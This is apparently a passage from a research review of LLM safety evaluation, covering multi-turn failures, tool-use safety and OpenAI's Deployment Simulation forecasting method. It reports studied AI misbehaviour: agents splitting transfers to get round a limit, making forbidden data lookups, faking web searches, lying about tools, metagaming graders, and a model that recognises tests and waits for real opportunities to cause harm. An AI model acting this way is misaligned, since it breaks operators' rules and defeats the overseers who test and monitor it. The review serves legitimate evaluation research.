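Some rewrites may also have changed the right answer. One original record contains a question about how to jailbreak an iPhone, meaning to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. The rewrite adds that the phone is an isolated test device for a university security project. ROME still labels this as unsafe, though a careful person might disagree. An automated reviewer checked that each rewrite was still dangerous. Three human experts also reviewed all 300 rewrites, but they rated difficulty, plausibility and fit with the category, not whether the danger remained.

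To improve the models' judgment, Zhang and Zhu retrieved the three most similar cases from a collection of 2,000 and added them to the prompt, each with its reasoning and a label of safe or unsafe. On the hidden-risk set, F1 rose for all six models, from 31.5 to 67.9 for GPT-4o and from 57.7 to 82.5 for DeepSeek-R1. On the shortcut set, GPT-4o caught 86% of the unsafe records, up from 47%, while its false alarms fell from 50% to 9% of the safe records, so the models weren't simply issuing more warnings.

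Choosing relevant cases mattered, since three fixed examples raised GPT-4o's hidden-risk score only to 50.2. The labels mattered too, and the score fell to 41.6 when Zhang and Zhu swapped "safe" and "unsafe" on the retrieved cases. The retrieved cases made the prompts about six times as long.

Newer models seem to have less to gain from retrieved cases. GPT-5.2 caught 84% of the hidden-risk records without help, 86% with the retrieved cases, and 88% with plain summaries of those cases. Without help, GPT-5 caught only 71% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 76%. These later tests left out the safe records, so they don't measure how many false alarms the models raised.

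### A request spread over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known controlled test on conversations in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and divided each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn to each of 15 models. Dividing an instruction also rewords it, so they also gave the models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list.

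When the models received the pieces of the request together in a list, they kept 95.1% of their original score on average. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, they lost 39%. Most of the drop therefore came from spreading the request over multiple turns, and in a smaller experiment two turns were enough to cause it. The models also became much less consistent. Their best runs were only somewhat worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with guesses, and then built on those early answers.

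They also tried restating the request, on four of the tasks and with two models:

| Model | Whole request | All pieces at once | One piece per turn | With a final restatement | Restated at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

A final message repeating everything the user had said recovered 44% of the lost performance for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repeating everything the user had said so far at each turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. The second pair of figures is more realistic because a real system doesn't know which message will be the user's last.

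After the final restatement, the model has the same information as in the list, yet it scores 14 to 18 points lower. Something earlier in the conversation must still be lowering the score, and the model's own replies are a likely cause. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this with five newer models, all of which scored lower when the request came in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, with Grok 4.5 at 0.164.

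The team then took the finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 50.9% of the wrong answers and made 14.7% of the right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 69% to 75%. Repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply worked about as well, so the benefit didn't come just from shortening the conversation.

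Removing the replies isn't a safe default, however. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls but fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. A deployer would need a way to keep replies where they help. Some of the apparent fixes and breaks may also be random, since Li and colleagues compared the edited conversations with the original runs rather than fresh runs of the unedited ones. When they ran 60 edits of single replies three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

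In a system that retrieves documents, some of the loss can occur before the model starts writing. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on 750 questions that each required facts from several documents. Spreading a question over several turns lowered the score by an average of 11.7% when the search used all of the user's messages, and 16.3% when it used only the latest. With BM25, a standard keyword search, putting the reworded pieces of a question into one message lost 11.7 points on a 100-point scale. Sending them one at a time recovered 5.2 of those points, because each turn triggered a new search.

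Restating the request recovered all of the lost score for retrieval methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords, but only part of it for other methods. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, so the loss isn't inevitable.

The measured loss from splitting a request over several turns depends on the baseline. *SCB* (2026) reports that four commercial voice systems scored 5 to 25 points lower when they received the pieces of a request over several turns than when they received all the pieces at once. But one of them, GPT-4o Realtime, scored 76.6% over several turns and only 70.0% on the original, unsplit request, so a tester who compared only those two conditions would have concluded that splitting the request improves performance.

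Models also do worse as more natural conversations go on, but the requests change too. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports that, over eight turns of changing requirements, each model broke some previously working behaviour in 40% to 73% of coding tasks. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss comes from the conversation itself.

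### The same request with tools attached

A model with tools can carry out actions that a chat model can only describe. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared the two using identical prompts and rules. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B handled bank transfers under rules that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a payment to get round the limit. One request was to move $2,000 as an "internal correction". Without tools, the model refused, citing the limit. With tools, it sent two payments of $1,000.

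With tools, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the prompt framed the transfer. It did so in 63% of cases even when the request was plain, with no added pressure. Mistral's rate was 0% on plain requests but reached 76% when the prompt described the transfer as an internal adjustment. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but in the results only Llama did. Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases.

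The comparison is imperfect because the two settings measure different things. Without a tool, a model cannot make a forbidden transfer and loses nothing by refusing. The study still shows that a correct refusal in chat is poor evidence about what a model will do with a payment tool. The study covers only one task and two fairly old models.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on requests for sensitive data such as patient records. All their runs had tools, so they compared what a model wrote with what it did in the same run. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call and also refused in its text in 21% of runs. The other five models did both in 2% to 8% of runs. They scored the text written after all tool calls had finished, so in some of these runs the model may have opened the records and then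 declined to pass them on, which would still break a rule against opening them.

They also tested the effect of changing only the deployer's instructions. Adding a short passage that told the model to check whether each action was authorised raised the share of runs with no forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2, and from 80% to 95% for Claude. Much of Claude's lead came from avoiding tools, since it made no tool call in 74% of its runs under the ordinary instructions. Among runs with at least one call, the six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time.

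An airline that needs its assistant to look up bookings should therefore count correct lookups as well as those the assistant shouldn't have made. Otherwise, a model that never looks up a booking will get the best safety score.

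## Testing a model on real conversations before release

Changing one property of a request at a time can show that a model fails in a certain way, but not how often it will fail once people are using it. Estimating that requires test inputs that contain the same kinds of request as deployment, in the same proportions, and most safety tests don't have them. In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that tests an unreleased model by replaying real conversations.

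### Why test prompts are a shifted distribution

Let T(x) be the probability of an input x in a test set, and e(x) the chance that the model misbehaves on it. The test measures the average of e(x) under T, while users experience the average under Q, the distribution of deployment inputs. These averages can differ greatly for the same model. Adversarial prompts make the gap especially wide, because testers choose prompts that cause failures.

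*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how failure rates on a test can differ from those in deployment. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include a test called Challenging Prompts, built from real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about graphic violence and to none of those about non-violent crime. In ChatGPT, the two failures occurred at similar rates, 13.7 and 11.4 per 100,000 answers.

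A test built from past failures also can't cover kinds of failure nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the blog post that accompanies the paper, points out that each new kind needs a new test, and that someone first has to know what to measure.

Test prompts often look artificial too. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes simple classifiers, called linear probes, trained to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using Llama-3.3-70B's internal activations. The probes classified existing deception tests as test-like.

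Adversarial tests are still the better way to find out what a model does in rare, dangerous situations, although they give poor estimates of frequency.

### The five steps

Deployment Simulation forecasts the behaviour of a new model, X, using conversations that people had with an earlier one, Y.

1. Sample conversation prefixes. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, with identifying information removed. It keeps each message and everything before it, which together form the prefix, and deletes everything after it.
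2. Regenerate the next answer. X answers the last message of each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Audit the answers. An automated procedure searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the team's list.
4. Estimate the rates. The team adds any new kinds to the list, fixes a grading prompt for each, and counts. The share of X's answers that show a misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
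5. Check the forecasts after release. The team applies the same grading prompts to real conversations with X and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y when model X answers conversation prefixes from Y's deployment, so 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 answers messages people sent to GPT-5.2.

Only the last answer in each conversation is new. If a passenger is on the sixth turn with an airline's assistant, X's answer follows five replies that Y wrote, including any mistakes in them. Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and found that the original replies can lower or raise the quality of a final answer, so keeping Y's replies could distort the rates. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments it didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

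### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before answering. It uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers. The team excluded enterprise customers, conversations with attached files and all traffic through OpenAI's API, which an airline would normally use to connect its assistant. The accuracy figures therefore apply to ordinary ChatGPT use.

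The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Both methods made this forecast for nine categories of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

That gap is probably smaller than it looks. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the test prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

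To judge forecasts of the rates themselves, Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error. For a forecast r₁ and an observed rate r₂, it is

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

The error is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 5 both have an error of 2. To keep the ratio finite when a count is zero, the team estimates each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of bad answers and N the number of answers. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 over all the forecasts.

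A much cheaper forecast is that each rate will stay where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The statistical test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts, which gives common misbehaviours the most weight, and two of these nearly cancelled out:

| Per 100,000 answers | Previous rate | Forecast | Observed |
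|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The simulation forecast the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But choosing those categories guarantees that a no-change forecast is wrong by at least that much, and a developer can't identify them beforehand. A developer can see beforehand where the simulation forecasts a large change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the previous production rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking).

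Simulating the old model as well as the new one gives a fairer comparison, because any constant bias affects both. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for the old model, GPT-5.2, and 36.5 for the new one, so the simulation implied almost no change. Comparing the new model's simulated rate with the 56.0 measured in production for GPT-5.2 would have suggested a sharp fall. The new model's observed rate was 63.4. The paper's forecasts of direction compare two simulated rates in this way.

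The timing also matters. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, meaning that the team filed them in advance. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Finally it corrected two errors that it found after seeing the results. The p-values changed each time:

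| Forecasts | Better than the previous rate? | Better than Challenging Prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, results unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, results seen | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Only the first row reports a forecast made before release, and there the simulation didn't clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory. The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than adversarial prompts do is therefore only suggestive, and there is no good evidence yet that it beats assuming no change.

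### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the team observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a developer relying on the simulation would have thought the problem nearly solved when it had roughly tripled. A forecast that the rate would stay the same would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

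An error of this size can't be due to chance. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would give three or four cases in 200,000 answers, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations available, while the observed rate would give about 70.

A forecast can go wrong because users' prompts have changed since the old conversations, or because the simulated setting differs from the live product. To separate the two, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment (5.4 → 5.4). The prompts then match, so any remaining difference from production comes from the setting. Comparing 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4 keeps the model and setting fixed and isolates the effect of the prompts. The two ratios multiply:

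forecast/observed = (forecast/same-prompt simulation) × (same-prompt simulation/observed).

Suppose the observed rate is 30, a simulation on the same prompts gives 10, and the forecast from older prompts is 12. The simulated setting makes the rate three times too low and the older prompts raise it by a factor of 1.2, so the forecast is 2.5 times too low. The two errors partly cancel, as some did in the study.

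Differences between the simulated setting and the live product caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched the product exactly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search run in a simulation may return different results from those a user would have seen. Calculator hacking depends on a tool, so a large error is likely there.

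Changes in users' prompts did comparatively little damage. This is more reassuring than the loss rates in LENS, although the two studies measure different things. But the GPT-5 models are closely related and were released within months of one another, and users may send quite different requests to a model that can suddenly do something new. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while a single model was in use, often by more than they differed between successive models. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling from the most recent weeks, but changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain some of the variation.

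The team also checked whether the audit in step 3 could find a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found it before release. This is one fairly common behaviour, which the team found in retrospect, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer or better hidden ones.

### Simulating the tools

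A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Each call may read or modify files, databases or websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, the tool simulator, write the response that each call would have produced. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

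- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services.

In the realism test, a GPT-5.4 judge saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

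The result applies only to this judge, and a stronger one might notice more. The team also used only tasks for which it had the complete code, and these are probably the easiest to reconstruct. A test in which GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex traffic with simulated tools provides more useful evidence. OpenAI reports that the misbehaviour rates in this test were only just within the error bars of the rates in real traffic.

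OpenAI has kept using the method. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's account of the model released in September 2026, cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. In that simulation, Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or measurable, that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results won't predict its behaviour in deployment. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as a test or real use. One monitor searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another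 monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how overseers will check or grade the answer.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | States that its alignment is under test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
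| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, and reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task.

The simulated conversations unsurprisingly look real, since they are real conversations with a new last answer, but the figures do show that regenerating the answer added no obvious clue. The rates near 100% are less alarming than they look, because the classifier relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a particular name. A model can also recognise a programming test without programming any differently. Metagaming is more worrying, because the model is taking the grader into account while it works.

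Testers can also make artificial prompts more realistic. Anthropic did this for Petri, its tool for generating test conversations, by rewriting scenarios and filtering out implausible ones. Both changes made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

It is less clear how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, rewriting test-like prompts to resemble real use made models more honest and less deceptive, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved well only when observed. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that behaviour also depends on what the model thinks is being tested, which a single rate of evaluation awareness does not show. Qwen3-32B complied with requests much more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability rather than safety.

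A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's probes found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the turns in behavioural tests of its Mythos model. In most of those turns, the chain of thought did not mention it. Transformer, a news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra states its awareness much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its own tests of Astra had lost much of their value as a result.

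Deployment Simulation avoids many of the clues that a model could use to recognise a test, but its graders also read the chain of thought to detect deception. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model's reasoning reveals less, the graders will miss more cases of deception both before and after release. The predicted and observed rates could then agree closely even though both are too low.

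### The safe-to-dangerous shift

The LessWrong essay *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that no test of a powerful model can be fully realistic. A test has to be safe, so its designers limit the harm the model can do, but a useful deployment has to let the model affect the world, which gives it some opportunity for harm. A capable model with harmful aims could look for this difference. It could behave well by default and cause harm only in the few cases where the opportunity was unmistakably real, so it wouldn't need to classify every situation correctly.

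According to the essay, measuring evaluation awareness has the same problem. Testers have to observe a model in deployment to find out whether it can tell tests from deployment, but the tests were supposed to make deployment safe first.

Several replies try to narrow the gap:

- Replay real conversations from an older model and fake the tool responses. This is essentially what OpenAI did with Codex. It makes the text realistic, but the model's actions still have no real effect, and the new model may have uses that the old one never had.
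- Build a "fake test" and a "fake deployment" and see whether the model can tell them apart. Both are really tests, so the result helps only if they are at least as easy to tell apart as a real test and a real deployment.
- Build a series of tests that range from obviously artificial to very realistic, and find the point at which the model stops recognising them. A sufficiently capable model could pretend to stop.

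*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes a partial way to check whether a model could distinguish testing from deployment, using people instead of the untrusted model. A team of experts, helped by language models, would explore both the test environment and a live one with real tools and internet access, and train a classifier on the records of what they found. If neither the experts nor the classifier could tell the environments apart, a model of roughly expert ability probably couldn't either.

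The authors acknowledge that a model might be better than people at deciding where to look for clues, that the experiment would be expensive, and that scheming could take other forms. A commenter adds that the most obviously real of a billion real uses may be far more convincing than anything in a much smaller set of tests, a possibility that sampling cannot rule out.

The argument is a strong reason not to treat a clean test result as proof that a capable agent would never do deliberate harm, but it is a much weaker objection to estimates of ordinary failures. An assistant that misstates a compensation rule doesn't do so because it has detected that the passenger is real. In plain chat, the model also receives the same text in simulation as in real use, and it can't check whether anyone will read its answer.

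### WildChat as a substitute for private data

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average symmetric multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is useful for finding large problems, but it isn't accurate enough to reliably rank two models that misbehave at similar rates.

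The blog post by Sheahan and Carroll adds GPT-5 and the older o3 to the paper's three models and covers 19 categories instead of 20, so its figures differ from the paper's. For example, when the grader couldn't read the model's chain of thought, as outsiders usually can't, the average error on the misalignment categories (deception and similar behaviour) rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post.

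WildChat is weakest on failures that involve tools or long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll judged six categories most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these categories than for the rest.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the post's average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories. A multiplicative error can't be below 1, so if six of the eight averaged 37 or more, the overall average would have to be well above 3.6. Predictions for the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical measure, so the weakness is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

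WildChat can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 of its prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the resulting ranking was nearly identical to the Petri ranking (a rank correlation of 0.97). Petri tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, so the agreement might mean that everyday failures predict serious ones, but it could equally mean that both scores mostly reflect general quality. GPT-5.4 may also favour other OpenAI models, and repeating the judging with o3 doesn't rule this out because o3 is an OpenAI model too.

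For a company that deploys a model, its own conversations are better test data than WildChat. Before switching models, the airline could draw a random sample of recent conversation prefixes, have both the old and new models answer them with read-only access to bookings, and grade both sets of answers. The same paired comparison can also test correction methods.

### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent conversations is

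1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, p is 10⁻⁷. In a simulation of 1 million conversations, np is 0.1, so the chance of seeing at least one example is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations, and the audit would still have to detect the failure. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

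OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A simulation that finds no failures therefore sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. If 1 million conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be 3 in a million, because the chance of seeing none at that rate is e^(−3), or about 5%.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky, and that 1% contains every instance of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The failure then occurs once in 100,000 risky conversations, so a million of them should contain about ten cases. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% gives the rate for all conversations. This works only if the classifier marks the conversations containing the failure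 as risky, so the team would also need to sample the conversations it marked as safe.

Testers have to construct the situation themselves when a failure is rarer still or depends on something only the new model can do. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model built for long tasks, turning the observed failures into adversarial tests. It reports that improvements on those tests carried over to safer behaviour in production.

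## Rewriting the prompt before the model answers

Prompt rewriting can serve two aims. It can make an unfamiliar input look more like the training inputs while still asking for the same thing, or it can supply details that an unclear request leaves out. The passenger's message "flght cancelled what do i get" comes out differently in each case:

| Aim | Rewritten message |
|---|---|
| Familiar wording | "My flight has been cancelled. What do I get?" |
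| Missing details | "My flight from Lyon to Rome was cancelled yesterday. What compensation does the airline owe me?" |

The reworded message is as vague as the original. The completed message takes the route and date from the booking, but the booking doesn't show whether the passenger wants compensation, a refund or a seat on the next flight, so "compensation" is a guess.

Information theory sets a limit on how much a rewriter can fill in. Let W be what the user wants, X the message and X′ a rewrite made from the message alone. Then

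I(W; X′) ≤ I(W; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The rewrite can't reveal more about the user's wishes than the message did, although the main model may find it easier to use. Any real addition has to come from somewhere else, such as earlier turns or a database.

### In-context rewriting

The in-context rewriting that O'Brien and colleagues tested on text classifiers aims only at familiar wording. It has four steps:

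1. Show familiar examples. The rewriting model, a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, receives 16 texts drawn at random from the classifier's training set, balanced across the classes but without their labels.
2. Rewrite the input. The prompt asks for a paraphrase of the new text as if it were one of the examples. The model produces four versions, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. Classify the original and all four rewrites.
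4. Combine the predictions, either by averaging the probabilities or by taking the most common label.

Test-time augmentation means running a model on several altered versions of an input and combining the results. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 50% chance of being positive and a 40% chance of being negative, but averages 30% and 60% on four rewrites of it. The averages over the original and the rewrites are 34% and 56%, so the label changes from positive to negative.

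BERT, a small classifier from 2018, gained 4.48 percentage points on unfamiliar data, averaged over three tasks. T5-Large, a somewhat bigger model, gained 2.66. Falcon-7B, the only instruction-tuned language model of the three, lost 0.67. The table compares BERT's accuracy on the unfamiliar data with the rewriting model's own.

| | Sentiment | Toxicity | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 52.1% | 53.9% | 88.6% |
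| Plain paraphrases | 55.2% | 64.7% | 89.0% |
| In-context rewriting | 57.2% | 61.1% | 89.7% |
| Rewriting model classifies the text itself | 50.6% | 71.8% | 80.5% |

O'Brien and colleagues call in-context rewriting the best method overall, and for BERT it did best on two of the three tasks. But plain paraphrasing, which uses no examples, had a higher average gain (4.79 points for BERT and 3.43 for T5) because it did much better on toxicity. Resemblance to the training data therefore can't be the main reason for the gains. Much of the improvement may come from combining predictions over several wordings.

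The news task is the cleanest test of unfamiliar wording, because its test set consists of familiar news articles rewritten as social media posts. The new style lowered BERT's score by 5.9 points, and in-context rewriting recovered 1.2 of them. On the toxicity task, rewriting helped only on non-toxic texts. A rewriter that softened every text would produce that pattern, since milder texts are more likely to be labelled "non-toxic".

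The team's gate sends an input for rewriting only if the entropy of the prediction is high. The formula for entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of label k. With three labels, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11, while 40%, 35% and 25% give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. The 57.74% saving in rewrites is an average of very different figures: 43% for sentiment, 34% for toxicity and 96% for news. It also had a cost, because BERT's average gain fell from 4.48 points to about 3.

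A classifier can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar text, and a gate based on its confidence will miss those errors. In the news result, BERT got 11.4% of the posts wrong, but the gate sent only 3.8% of all posts for rewriting, so at least two-thirds of the errors never reached the rewriter.

### Larger and newer models

These results are now mostly of historical interest. O'Brien and colleagues themselves thought the method was unlikely to help when the main model is a large language model, and later tests have given mixed results.

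Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, had Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B each rewrite their own inputs. They used 300 product reviews and 100 medical cases, and assumed without checking that both were unlike the training data. In-context rewriting raised Mixtral's accuracy from 80.7% to 85.0% on the reviews and from 37% to 41% on the medical cases. Llama-2-13B's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.2% on the reviews and from 21% to 16% on the medical cases. The medical differences are only four or five answers, so chance could explain them. Llama-2-7B's results are unusable because one rewriting result is listed with 60% accuracy and 16% recall, and the two figures should match, as they do for the other models.

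Yang and colleagues also noticed that the models often gave a neutral or positive tone to sentences that weren't explicitly negative, which changes the right answer in a sentiment test.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, ran a much better controlled test on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. They had a model paraphrase each question several times and answer every version, then took a majority vote. The paraphrases didn't imitate any training data. For comparison, they also took a majority vote over repeated answers to the original question. This matters because voting can raise accuracy even without paraphrasing.

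Over six benchmarks with 400 questions each, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.8 points from voting over paraphrases and 0.9 from voting over repeated answers. About half the gain therefore came from asking more than once. Misspelt versions of the question produced more disagreement between answers than paraphrases did but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, so variety is less useful when it damages the meaning. The team also compared three sizes of model on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test in 14 languages:

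| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 79.75% | 85.50% | 88.25% |
| Vote over repeated answers | 81.00% | 86.75% | 88.25% |
| Vote over misspelt versions | 81.25% | 86.75% | 87.00% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 82.50% | 87.50% | 88.50% |

Paraphrasing gave Opus one more right answer out of 400 questions, and stronger models probably have even less to gain. Haiku with paraphrases still scored below Sonnet with a single answer, so a deployer who can afford the larger model is better off using it. Using a stronger model to write the paraphrases didn't reliably help. Majority voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which rules out most of what people ask a chat assistant to write.

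### Rewriting prompts that had failed

Benchmark questions are usually clear, so they are a poor test of rewriting's other aim, which is to supply what a request leaves out. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked for unclear requests in WildChat for their paper *Conversational User-AI Intervention*. They selected English conversations in which the user had shown dissatisfaction and took the prompt just before the dissatisfaction appeared. They kept the five most common combinations of topic and purpose, about 4,900 conversations.

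A rewriting model received that prompt and the earlier conversation. It judged whether the prompt needed changing, listed what to improve, and wrote a new version, noting any assumptions it made. A chat model answered the new version, and GPT-4o compared that answer with the one the user originally received. When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the answering, the new answer won 79.6% of the comparisons and lost 19.1%.

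Comparing GPT-4o's answers to the rewritten prompts with WildChat's original answers mixes the effect of rewriting with two others. The original answers came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team also chose conversations in which the original answer had disappointed someone, so even a second attempt at the unchanged prompt would often have looked better. The missing comparison is between GPT-4o's answers to the rewritten prompts and its answers to the original ones.

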